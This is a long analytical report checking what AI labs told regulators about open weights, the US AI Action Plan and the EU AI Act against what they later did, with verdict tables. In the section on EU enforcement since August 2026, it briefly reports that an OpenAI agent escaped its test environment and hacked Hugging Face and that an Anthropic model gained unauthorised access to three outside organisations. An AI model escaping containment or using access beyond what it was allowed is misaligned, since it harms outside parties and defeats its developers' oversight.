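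Microsoft has kept publishing small models under permissive licences, such as Phi-3 in April 2024. It released Phi-4 on its own cloud platform in December 2024 and for general download in January 2025, which resembles the phased release it had recommended. It also made a mistake that illustrated its own warning. In April 2024, less than three weeks after the filing, a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost immediately, saying it had accidentally skipped the required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and put copies online.

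In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the public code for VibeVoice, a speech generator, after discovering that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Copies of that model also stayed in circulation. Microsoft's filing had recommended that developers assess the risks before release, and the company usually seems to have done so. WizardLM-2 is a clear exception, so the verdict is "partly matched". The WizardLM-2 team's explanation suggests carelessness rather than insincerity, since the company had a rule that the team forgot to follow.

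Stability AI carried out both of its plans quickly, even though it was short of money and its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had resigned in the month of the filing. It published Stable Audio Open on 5 June 2024 and a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 a week later. In October it published a larger image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with about 8 billion parameters.

Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models closed, but in July 2026 it opposed blanket bans on open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Dario Amodei as urging caution because developers can hardly monitor such models and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had made much the same points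 in 2024. A lab can therefore defend other developers' right to publish weights without intending to publish its own.

### Would commercial interest have predicted the same releases?

A forecaster who had read none of the filings could have predicted in March 2024 that labs selling access to their best models would keep those models closed, and that labs earning their money elsewhere might give theirs away. This prediction would have been right about OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's best models, and about Meta for at least a year.

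The rule also explains the smaller open models. Five weeks before its filing, Google launched Gemma to compete with Meta and several start-ups (Kahn, 2024, *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*). Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run models, so it can also profit from other companies' open models. A Microsoft spokesperson cited by the NTIA gave this reason for the company's support of Llama 2, even though Llama 2 competed with models from Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

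Commercial reasoning also gave some warning of the change at Meta. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the time open models took to catch up with the best closed ones. If training costs keep growing, a company has more reason to charge for its models. Meta had made a similar point about its own models, so its filing and its commercial interest supported the same prediction, though neither showed when the change would come.

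The simple rule did worse on OpenAI's open models. In March 2024 most forecasters would probably have given a low probability to OpenAI publishing the weights of a strong language model within 18 months. Its filing should have raised that estimate slightly, since a lab that meant never to publish weights again had less reason to praise open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful comparison because both sell access to closed models. OpenAI told the NTIA that open weights had a place and later published some, while Anthropic filed nothing and published none. This difference suggests that filings may help predict releases, but forecasters could also have predicted it from OpenAI's earlier open models, such as GPT-2 and the speech recogniser Whisper.

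The filings improved forecasts most when a lab gave a detail that forecasters could not already infer from its business. Stability AI had been selling its audio generator as a closed product, so its plan for an open version was new information. An open Stable Diffusion 3 was easier to predict, because Stability AI had announced the model in February and had a long record of publishing image models. OpenAI's description of how to test an open model was also informative. Google's call for a very high safety threshold was much less informative, because a threshold for the most capable open models would have burdened Meta but not Google.

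The verdicts below on claims without a deadline are provisional, since the three-year period for this docket runs until March 2027.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights and APIs are both useful ways to release models (OpenAI) | March 2024 | It published two open models in August 2025 and kept its best models closed | Matched |
| Tests of open models should include malicious modification (OpenAI) | March 2024 | It trained gpt-oss to be dangerous and published the results | Matched |
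| OpenAI will not deploy a High system without safeguards | March 2024 | It added safeguards to ChatGPT agent and later High models | Matched |
| Those safeguards must bring the risk down to Medium (OpenAI) | March 2024 | It abolished the Medium level in April 2025, before its first High system | Not testable |
| Meta decides case by case whether to publish a model | March 2024 | It published Llama 3 and 4, then kept Muse Spark closed in 2026 | Not testable; any choice would fit |
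| The most capable models should meet a very high safety threshold before open release (Google) | March 2024 | It published only smaller Gemma models and kept Gemini closed | Matched |
| Developers might first offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period (Google) | March 2024 | It has not published the weights of its most capable models | Not testable |
| Developers should assess risks before releasing a model (Microsoft) | March 2024 | It has a review process, but a team skipped a required test for WizardLM-2 | Partly matched |
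| Stable Diffusion 3 is forthcoming (Stability AI) | March 2024 | It published a medium-sized version in June 2024 | Matched |
| Open audio models will follow in due course (Stability AI) | March 2024 | It published Stable Audio Open in June 2024 | Matched |
| Anthropic's position on open weights | No known filing | It has kept Claude closed and opposed blanket bans in 2026 | Missing |

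## Did filings for the 2025 US AI Action Plan match what labs then built and sold?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mostly used their filings for President Trump's AI Action Plan to ask for help with things they were already doing. By the deadline of 15 March 2025, they had asked the White House for more electricity, easier sales to government agencies and, in several cases, protection for training on copyrighted work. The filings therefore led to fewer surprises than OpenAI's open models of 2025, which would have surprised many people who looked only at the company's business.

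Checking such a request means asking whether the government adopted it, whether the company acted in line with it, and whether any forecast in the filing came true. The answers can differ, since a lab may build its data centres even if an agency refuses to speed up permits. The verdicts below are based on the company's conduct, except where the claim is itself a forecast.

After the plan came out on 23 July 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its filing. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also asked for faster permits, and Anthropic's own filing praised the administration for making energy a priority from its first day in office. A company can easily ask for what it already knows the government wants to do, so a match between a filing and the plan is weak evidence that the filing influenced the plan.

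### A study of all 10,068 responses

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 responses closely. These came from 16 large technology companies, 5 smaller ones, 4 venture capital organisations, 6 industry associations, 3 companies in other sectors, and 11 academic, professional and advocacy groups or think tanks. They also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify every response by type of organisation and by "worldview". Each response could have two of the six worldviews, which included "accelerationist", for those who want speed and little regulation, and "safety advocate", for those most worried about catastrophic risks. The model discarded 485 responses as off-topic or too vague, leaving 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society".

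Industry mostly wanted American leadership, new infrastructure, light regulation and a single national standard in place of state AI laws. Civil society groups wanted audits for bias, ways for people to challenge harmful decisions, and freedom for states to experiment. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. They generally didn't discuss safety either, with Anthropic the main exception. Carvão and colleagues described OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists and Microsoft as an advocate of "responsible AI" through voluntary standards.

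The categories are rough. "Civil society" included every individual who commented, all trade associations, and companies such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of organisation types and 85% of worldviews, but the paper gives no agreement rate with human coders. The researchers told Gemini to apply the label "national security hawk" to comments that stressed American leadership in global competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so some commenters may have received that label just for answering the question.

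A forecaster should also check the study's quotations against the filings. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime". In the copy on Anthropic's website, the company says only that the theft could "significantly harm" the regime.

### Power, permits and 50 gigawatts

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called a possible shortage of new energy "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed a law to expand power lines and gas pipelines on the scale of the 1956 highways act. He also proposed zones where AI projects could skip some environmental reviews. Amazon wanted faster approval of nuclear projects, and Microsoft wanted a modernised grid and more American production of grid parts, according to PYMNTS's *What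 Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Meta devoted most of its filing to open models.

The government adopted much of this. The plan is not binding, but Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* notes that Trump also signed three executive orders that bind federal agencies, including one to speed up permits for data centres.

The companies also kept building. By September 2025, OpenAI and its partners had planned sites with nearly seven gigawatts of capacity for their Stargate project (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt). *Microsoft built a community-first AI infrastructure framework* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Michigan regulators approved 1.4 gigawatts for one Stargate site without a hearing. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of a nuclear plant in Illinois for 20 years, and Amazon expanded its contract with one in Pennsylvania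 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic had mostly rented computing power from Amazon and Google, but in November it announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York.

Anthropic (2025) suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, which became the most quoted number in the docket. PYMNTS reported this policy preference as a projection of what American developers would need, while Just Security correctly called it a proposed target. Anthropic did forecast that the country would need "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, and that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about five gigawatts.

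Four months later, Anthropic turned the 50 gigawatts into a forecast. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector was on track to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. This is a year later than the original target, and it drops the word "additional", so capacity that already existed in March 2025 would count. A coder who treated the two statements as one claim could judge it true too easily.

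Lehane wrote in October 2025 that the United States added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024. Reaching Anthropic's target by the end of 2027 would take about 18 gigawatts a year for AI alone, roughly a third of the 2024 total.

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of 2027. If it means the end, nobody can check the target or the five-gigawatt forecast until then. Adding up press releases in the meantime would overstate the total, because a lab, its landlord and its power supplier may all announce the same site, and some sites will never open.

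Anthropic also warned that without enough power, American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas". OpenAI announced a data centre in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but it had the Trump administration's support and kept expanding in the United States. Anthropic's warning can't be tested because it didn't say how much power would be enough.

### Who pays for the data centres?

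OpenAI's filing is harder to reconcile with its later statements about government financial support. In it, Lehane supported government "offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure (offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces), along with tax credits and loans. In October OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. A week or so later, its finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing. After strong criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

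Altman's statement doesn't fully contradict the filing, because promising to buy computing power is different from promising to repay a lab's debts. But the filing also mentioned "credit enhancement", which means making loans safer for lenders, so the verdict is "partly matched".

Local residents have objected to data centres partly because they fear higher electricity bills. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise other people's prices. Tom's Hardware thought other companies were unlikely to spend much on local communities until the law required it. But the next month Anthropic promised to cover all of its grid costs, according to 3DTested's *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases*. Anthropic's filing, which had asked the government to consider spending federal money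 on energy projects, gave no basis for predicting this promise.

### Chip exports

The companies disagreed most about exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American AI chips freely, most countries faced limits, and China and a few others could not buy them at all. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, though Microsoft made its case in a blog post. Google objected that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

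Anthropic wanted stricter controls. Under the rule, a buyer in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic asked the government to consider lowering that limit because smugglers could exploit it. It also wanted the government to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It argued that the H20 was good at generating text, which labs do in huge quantities when they train models by trial and error.

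The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A coder who looked in June would have recorded Anthropic's request on the H20 as adopted, and one who looked in August, as rejected. The government also announced in May that it would drop the diffusion rule, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

Anthropic acted more consistently. It publicly defended the diffusion rule, which drew an angry response from Nvidia, and supported a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies that were majority-owned by Chinese firms, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its willingness to lose that revenue is much better evidence of its views than the filing. Amodei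 had also expressed those views before the filing, in a January essay supporting export controls.

Microsoft and Amazon also backed the bill on chip priority, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, so their commercial interest was enough to predict their support.

Under OpenAI's proposal, countries would reach the top tier by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". OpenAI then chose to build in the United Arab Emirates, which is ruled by hereditary monarchs and imprisons critics. Lehane had also wanted to expand sales in middle-tier countries under stricter security, so the project fits the proposal's commercial aims better than its democratic ones.

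### Sales to the government

All six companies wanted federal agencies to use more AI. OpenAI complained that the government's security approval for a cloud product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. It also offered to develop models trained on classified data. Anthropic proposed finding every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and adding AI where appropriate. Google wanted agencies to buy from several suppliers, which would help it compete with Microsoft.

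The companies then marketed their products aggressively to the federal government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its products to agencies for a dollar, and Google charged 47 cents. Microsoft and Amazon offered discounts, and PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption* describes an arrangement to make Meta's models more accessible to every federal department. The Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each.

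These sales were easy to foresee. In November 2024, Anthropic had begun supplying defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and Meta had opened its Llama models to military users. OpenAI had launched a government version of ChatGPT in January 2025.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was harder to foresee. In February 2026 the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March.

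In its filing, Anthropic had urged the department to use "the full extent" of its powers to speed up purchases, so a reader would have expected it to be an eager supplier. It had also recommended following an October 2024 national security framework that prohibits some uses of AI. But Google had asked the government to keep existing restrictions too, so that recommendation would not have set Anthropic apart, and Anthropic's published usage policy was a better clue.

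### Security testing and copyright

The main testing agreements predated the filings. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to new models before and after release. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve the institute. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership and suggested "reimagining" the institute to run it. Microsoft supported NIST more generally, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

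In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it running. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with it. In September 2025 both companies reported that its testers had found weaknesses in their systems, which the companies then fixed. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements with it in May 2026.

Anthropic thought the law should require tests if there was evidence that AI posed critical risks to national security, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence. A coder who left out this condition would have expected Anthropic to campaign for compulsory testing at once.

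On copyright, OpenAI argued that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security", because Chinese developers would use the data anyway. Google asked for balanced rules that would keep public material available for training. Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known.

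Trump said at the plan's launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from, but the plan did not mention copyright and he issued no order to that effect. The three companies continued to train on copyrighted works and defend the practice. Anthropic's filing did not mention copyright, although authors were suing the company at the time, so its position in this docket counts as missing.

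### What the companies' spending had already shown

Anyone who followed the companies' announcements to investors could have predicted most of the construction without reading the filings. By early February 2025, Google had announced capital spending of about $75 billion for the year, Amazon about $100 billion and Meta $60–65 billion. Microsoft had agreed in September 2024 to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, and OpenAI had announced the $500 billion Stargate project in January. Amazon later welcomed the Action Plan, saying it aligned with the company's "ongoing efforts and investments".

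Suppose a forecaster already thought there was a 95% chance that a lab would greatly expand its data centres. If 95% of labs planning such an expansion would ask for faster permits, and 90% of other labs would too, the request has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raises the forecast to 95.3%.

A spending figure in a filing can add information if it is new and precise, but these figures often weren't. Microsoft wrote that it was investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. It had already announced in January that it would spend about $80 billion in the fiscal year ending that June, more than half of it in the United States, and Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* (2025) repeated this. The two figures cover different periods, so one can't confirm the other.

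Lobbying was just as predictable. Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would ask the Senate for faster permits and more government data, two months after the company had asked the White House for both. Repeating a request takes little effort, and Microsoft had no reason to change its position.

| Claim | Date | Government's response | Company's conduct or outcome | Verdict |
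|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for power and data centres should be faster (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | March 2025 | Adopted, partly by executive order | They kept building or planning new sites | Matched |
| The country should aim for 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | No such target in the plan | It kept asking for more power, but changed the figure to a total of 50 by 2028 | Partly matched |
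| Training one frontier model will take about five gigawatts by 2027 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | — | The deadline may be as late as the end of 2027 | Not testable yet |
| Developers may have to move abroad without enough power (Anthropic) | March 2025 | — | It never defined "enough" | Not testable |
| Government guarantees and credit should support AI infrastructure (OpenAI) | March 2025 | — | It sought tax credits, but Altman rejected guarantees for its data centres | Partly matched |
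| Microsoft is investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025 | March 2025 | — | Its other published figure covers a different period | Not testable |
| Chip controls should be tighter, including on the H20 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | H20 restricted in April, allowed again in July | It kept lobbying and cut off Chinese-owned customers | Matched |
| Countries that use AI to promote freedom should get easier access to chips (OpenAI) | March 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | It planned a data centre in the United Arab Emirates | Partly matched |
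| Agencies should adopt AI faster (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) | March 2025 | Adopted | They offered discounts or easier access | Matched |
| Agencies should adopt AI faster (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Adopted, then Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude | It sold to agencies but refused two military uses | Partly matched |
| The government should keep the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Kept under a new name | It continued to submit models for testing | Matched |
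| The law should allow training on copyrighted work (Google, Meta, OpenAI) | March 2025 | Not in the plan | They continued to train on it and defend the practice | Matched |
| Anthropic's position on copyright | Not in its filing | — | — | Missing |

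## Did labs act on what they told the European Union?

In their filings on the US Action Plan, labs asked a friendly government for help. In Brussels, many of the same companies tried to soften a binding law, the AI Act, and some warned that they might withhold products or leave. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes strict duties on uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk", such as sorting job applicants, and separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

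The European Commission consulted the public on a White Paper of policy options in 2020, on its draft law in 2021, on general-purpose models in 2024 and on simplifying EU digital law in 2025. But labs made many of their most informative statements elsewhere, in meetings, interviews and a document they had not meant to publish.

### What companies wanted in 2020

The White Paper consultation drew 1,216 contributions between 20 February and 14 June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith used them in *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024) to compare what businesses and other groups wanted. They dropped 460 contributions that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU, which left 505. About 40% of these came from companies and business associations, roughly a quarter of which were in technology. A company headquartered outside Europe could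 stay in the sample if it gave a European address.

Respondents had rated a list of points from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), so the researchers did not have to interpret any text. They averaged six ratings of possible harms, such as discrimination, into a score for concern about AI, and six ratings of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for strictness.

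Businesses scored 3.92 for concern and 4.18 for strictness, compared with 4.60 and 4.72 for NGOs. Technology businesses scored 4.06 for strictness and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

Even technology companies thus rated mandatory rules as important. Their ratings were poor evidence that they would welcome the AI Act, because the White Paper proposed the requirements mainly for high-risk uses. A company could rate human oversight a 5 and later argue that its own product was not high-risk. Tallberg and colleagues did not track what the respondents did later.

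The written comments were more specific. For example, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation".

The 2021 consultation came too early to show what labs thought of the rules that would matter most to them. The Commission's draft hardly dealt with general-purpose models. EU governments and members of the European Parliament developed rules for those models after the consultation closed, and labs lobbied officials directly.

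### OpenAI's unpublished paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper on the subject. Perrigo (2023) made both documents public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after requesting them under freedom of information rules.

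OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as human work, and argued that labelling AI content would be enough. It also wanted to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and wanted lighter treatment for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

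OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the draft law had changed a lot since.

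In the paper, OpenAI specified the wording it wanted deleted. Its 2023 public filing on accountability was more general. A reader of the paper would have been better prepared for Sam Altman's criticism of the AI Act in May 2023 than someone who had only heard him ask the Senate for licensing eight days earlier.

In 2022 OpenAI also described its voluntary safeguards and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. One safeguard was a ban on generating images of specific individuals. In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules to allow images of many public figures. The change does not make the 2022 description false, but it shows that the argument was weak, because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard after officials have relied on it.

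OpenAI has been more consistent about labelling. It began adding origin information to the images it generates in early 2024, before the law required it. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content and now also marks audio, but not yet text.

OpenAI wrote the paper, which discusses GPT-3, in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute places OpenAI's lobbying in 2023 and mentions GPT-4, so a coder who relied on the institute's summary could wrongly conclude that OpenAI wrote the paper while asking Washington for licences.

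### Altman's warning

On 24 May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. TIME reported that he objected mainly to the high-risk label and said there were "technical limits to what's possible". Malay Mail (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, responded by accusing him of "blackmail". Two days after his remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

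The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, so the condition in Altman's warning was never met and nobody found out whether OpenAI would have left. His other remarks that week also made the warning less credible, because they suggested he expected officials to soften the rule and so risked little by threatening to leave over it. DW (2023) quotes him as saying of the draft, "we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

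Meta had given investors a similar warning in its annual report for 2021, saying it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it lost every legal way to transfer data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish data protection regulator ordered Meta to stop the transfers. A new agreement between the EU and the United States provided another legal basis before Meta had to stop, so this warning wasn't tested either.

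Both cases are therefore only weak support for the earlier prediction that companies seldom carry out their threats.

### What labs withheld or delayed

Labs have nevertheless launched many products later in the EU than elsewhere, and Meta has excluded Europeans from some of its model licences.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, a chatbot (Google) | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
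| Claude's website (Anthropic) | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode (OpenAI) | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 month |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images (Meta) | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | — |
| Sora, a video generator (OpenAI) | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
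| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | — |
| Muse, an agent (Meta) | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months |

Meta gave the clearest notice. In July 2024 it told *Axios* that it would release a Llama model able to process images, but not in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. Two months later it released the model and withheld it from the EU. The decision cost Meta much less than leaving Europe would have cost OpenAI, because Meta does not charge for most uses of Llama. Europeans could also still use products that other companies had built with the models.

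The reasons companies or regulators gave for these decisions mostly concerned data protection, not the AI Act. Google postponed Bard after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta was in a dispute with the same regulator over training on Europeans' public posts. A forecaster who followed only the AI Act would have missed the main legal obstacle.

There is also no sign yet that the Act has lengthened the delays. Meta's first assistant took 18 months to reach the EU. Its more capable agent took three months, according to the launch dates in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's EU launch four months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. One product is weak evidence, but Meta could have delayed the launch if it thought those rules were unworkable.

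The Commission's simplification proposals may be a better test of the companies' explanations. The Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025 and published a package on 19 November that also covers data protection, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act amendments on 7 May 2026. The deal postpones the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

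The delay does not directly help developers of general-purpose models, whose duties already applied. If data protection law was Meta's real obstacle, changing it should speed up Meta's European launches more than changing the high-risk rules would. If the launches stay just as slow after data protection law changes, Meta's explanation will look less convincing.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

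Labs can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

A lab that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. The European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. Even a lab that dislikes the Act can therefore benefit from signing, so signing is weaker evidence of support for regulation than endorsing a bill.

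Labs that answered the Commission's 2024 consultation did so before there was a draft, so their later reactions to actual text are a better guide to what they would do.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft code as it stood. He rejected the final version in July. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his complaint that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

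Google also criticised the drafts in February, when Kent Walker called them a step in the wrong direction. It later signed the code, but warned that the code and the Act could still slow down AI in Europe. The experts had revised the text after February, and the changes may have been enough for Google, though not for Meta. The two companies' criticism sounded similar, so it was a less useful clue than Kaplan's statement of what Meta would do.

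xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The other large labs were easier to predict. OpenAI said soon after the code was published that it would sign. In a Reuters interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Brad Smith of Microsoft said his company was likely to sign. Anthropic had not taken a public position when Meta refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. It announced three days later that it would sign, so a forecast that treated its silence as opposition would have been wrong.

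Mistral, a French lab, joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Shortly afterward, it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the Act.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories by September 2026, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were all still on it.

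A forecaster could have predicted most of these signatures from the companies' commercial interests. The five companies sell AI services to European businesses, which presumably prefer a supplier with a clear legal position. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to gain by signing. Kaplan's February statement still helped, because a forecaster who considered only the benefits of signing might have expected Meta to accept the final version.

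### Conduct since enforcement began

Breaking a promise to follow the code became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early September, the Commission had sent questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to selected developers. It did not name them, and it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

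OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the safety chapter, soon attracted more scrutiny. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Euronews reported that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month or in January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

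Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear which category applies when an agent escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company.

The code's safety chapter provides a more specific test of the companies' promises. It commits signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office, normally within five days of learning about them. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. His complaint does not prove that OpenAI failed to report the breach, so it is too early to judge whether the company kept this commitment.

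Both companies cooperated to some extent before they had to. Besides handing over the documents, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model by June, according to Pisonero Hernández.

These cases do not show that signatories behave worse than Meta. Investigations, like lawsuits by authors, are an uneven sample of companies' behavior, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents themselves.

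### Did labs tell Brussels and Washington different things?

Altman's requests in Washington and his criticism in London were compatible in principle. He wanted licences for highly capable future models, whereas the high-risk label could have applied to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. He also told his London audience that he preferred an approach between the usual European and American ones.

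Microsoft similarly argued in Brussels that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, but in Washington it supported licences for developers of highly capable models.

The two companies were friendlier to regulation in Washington than in Brussels, and the state of the law explains this better than a wish to please each audience. In May 2023 Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, so a lab could support licensing without soon having to comply with it. The European Parliament was three weeks away from voting on specific duties. If the companies had only been telling officials what they wanted to hear, they should have been friendlier in Brussels, where officials were already committed to regulation.

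OpenAI's later behaviour supports this explanation. In 2024 it also opposed SB 1047, a California bill with specific requirements. In 2025 it signed the European code, even though the code's safety chapter also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The AI Act was already law by then, so refusing to sign would not have removed the company's duties.

Google and Meta told the European Union and the United States much the same thing. Google opposed a high-risk label for general-purpose models in Europe and wanted rules for particular uses, as it did in its American filings. Meta lobbied against strict duties for developers in both places, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic supported rules for developers in both places. It announced that it would sign the European code in the same month that it proposed a transparency law for the United States.

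The audience still affected what labs emphasised. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies. In July it agreed to a European code with a copyright chapter, and it soon asked California to accept that kind of commitment too. The two positions are compatible, but anyone who read only the March filing would have underestimated OpenAI's willingness to accept European rules.

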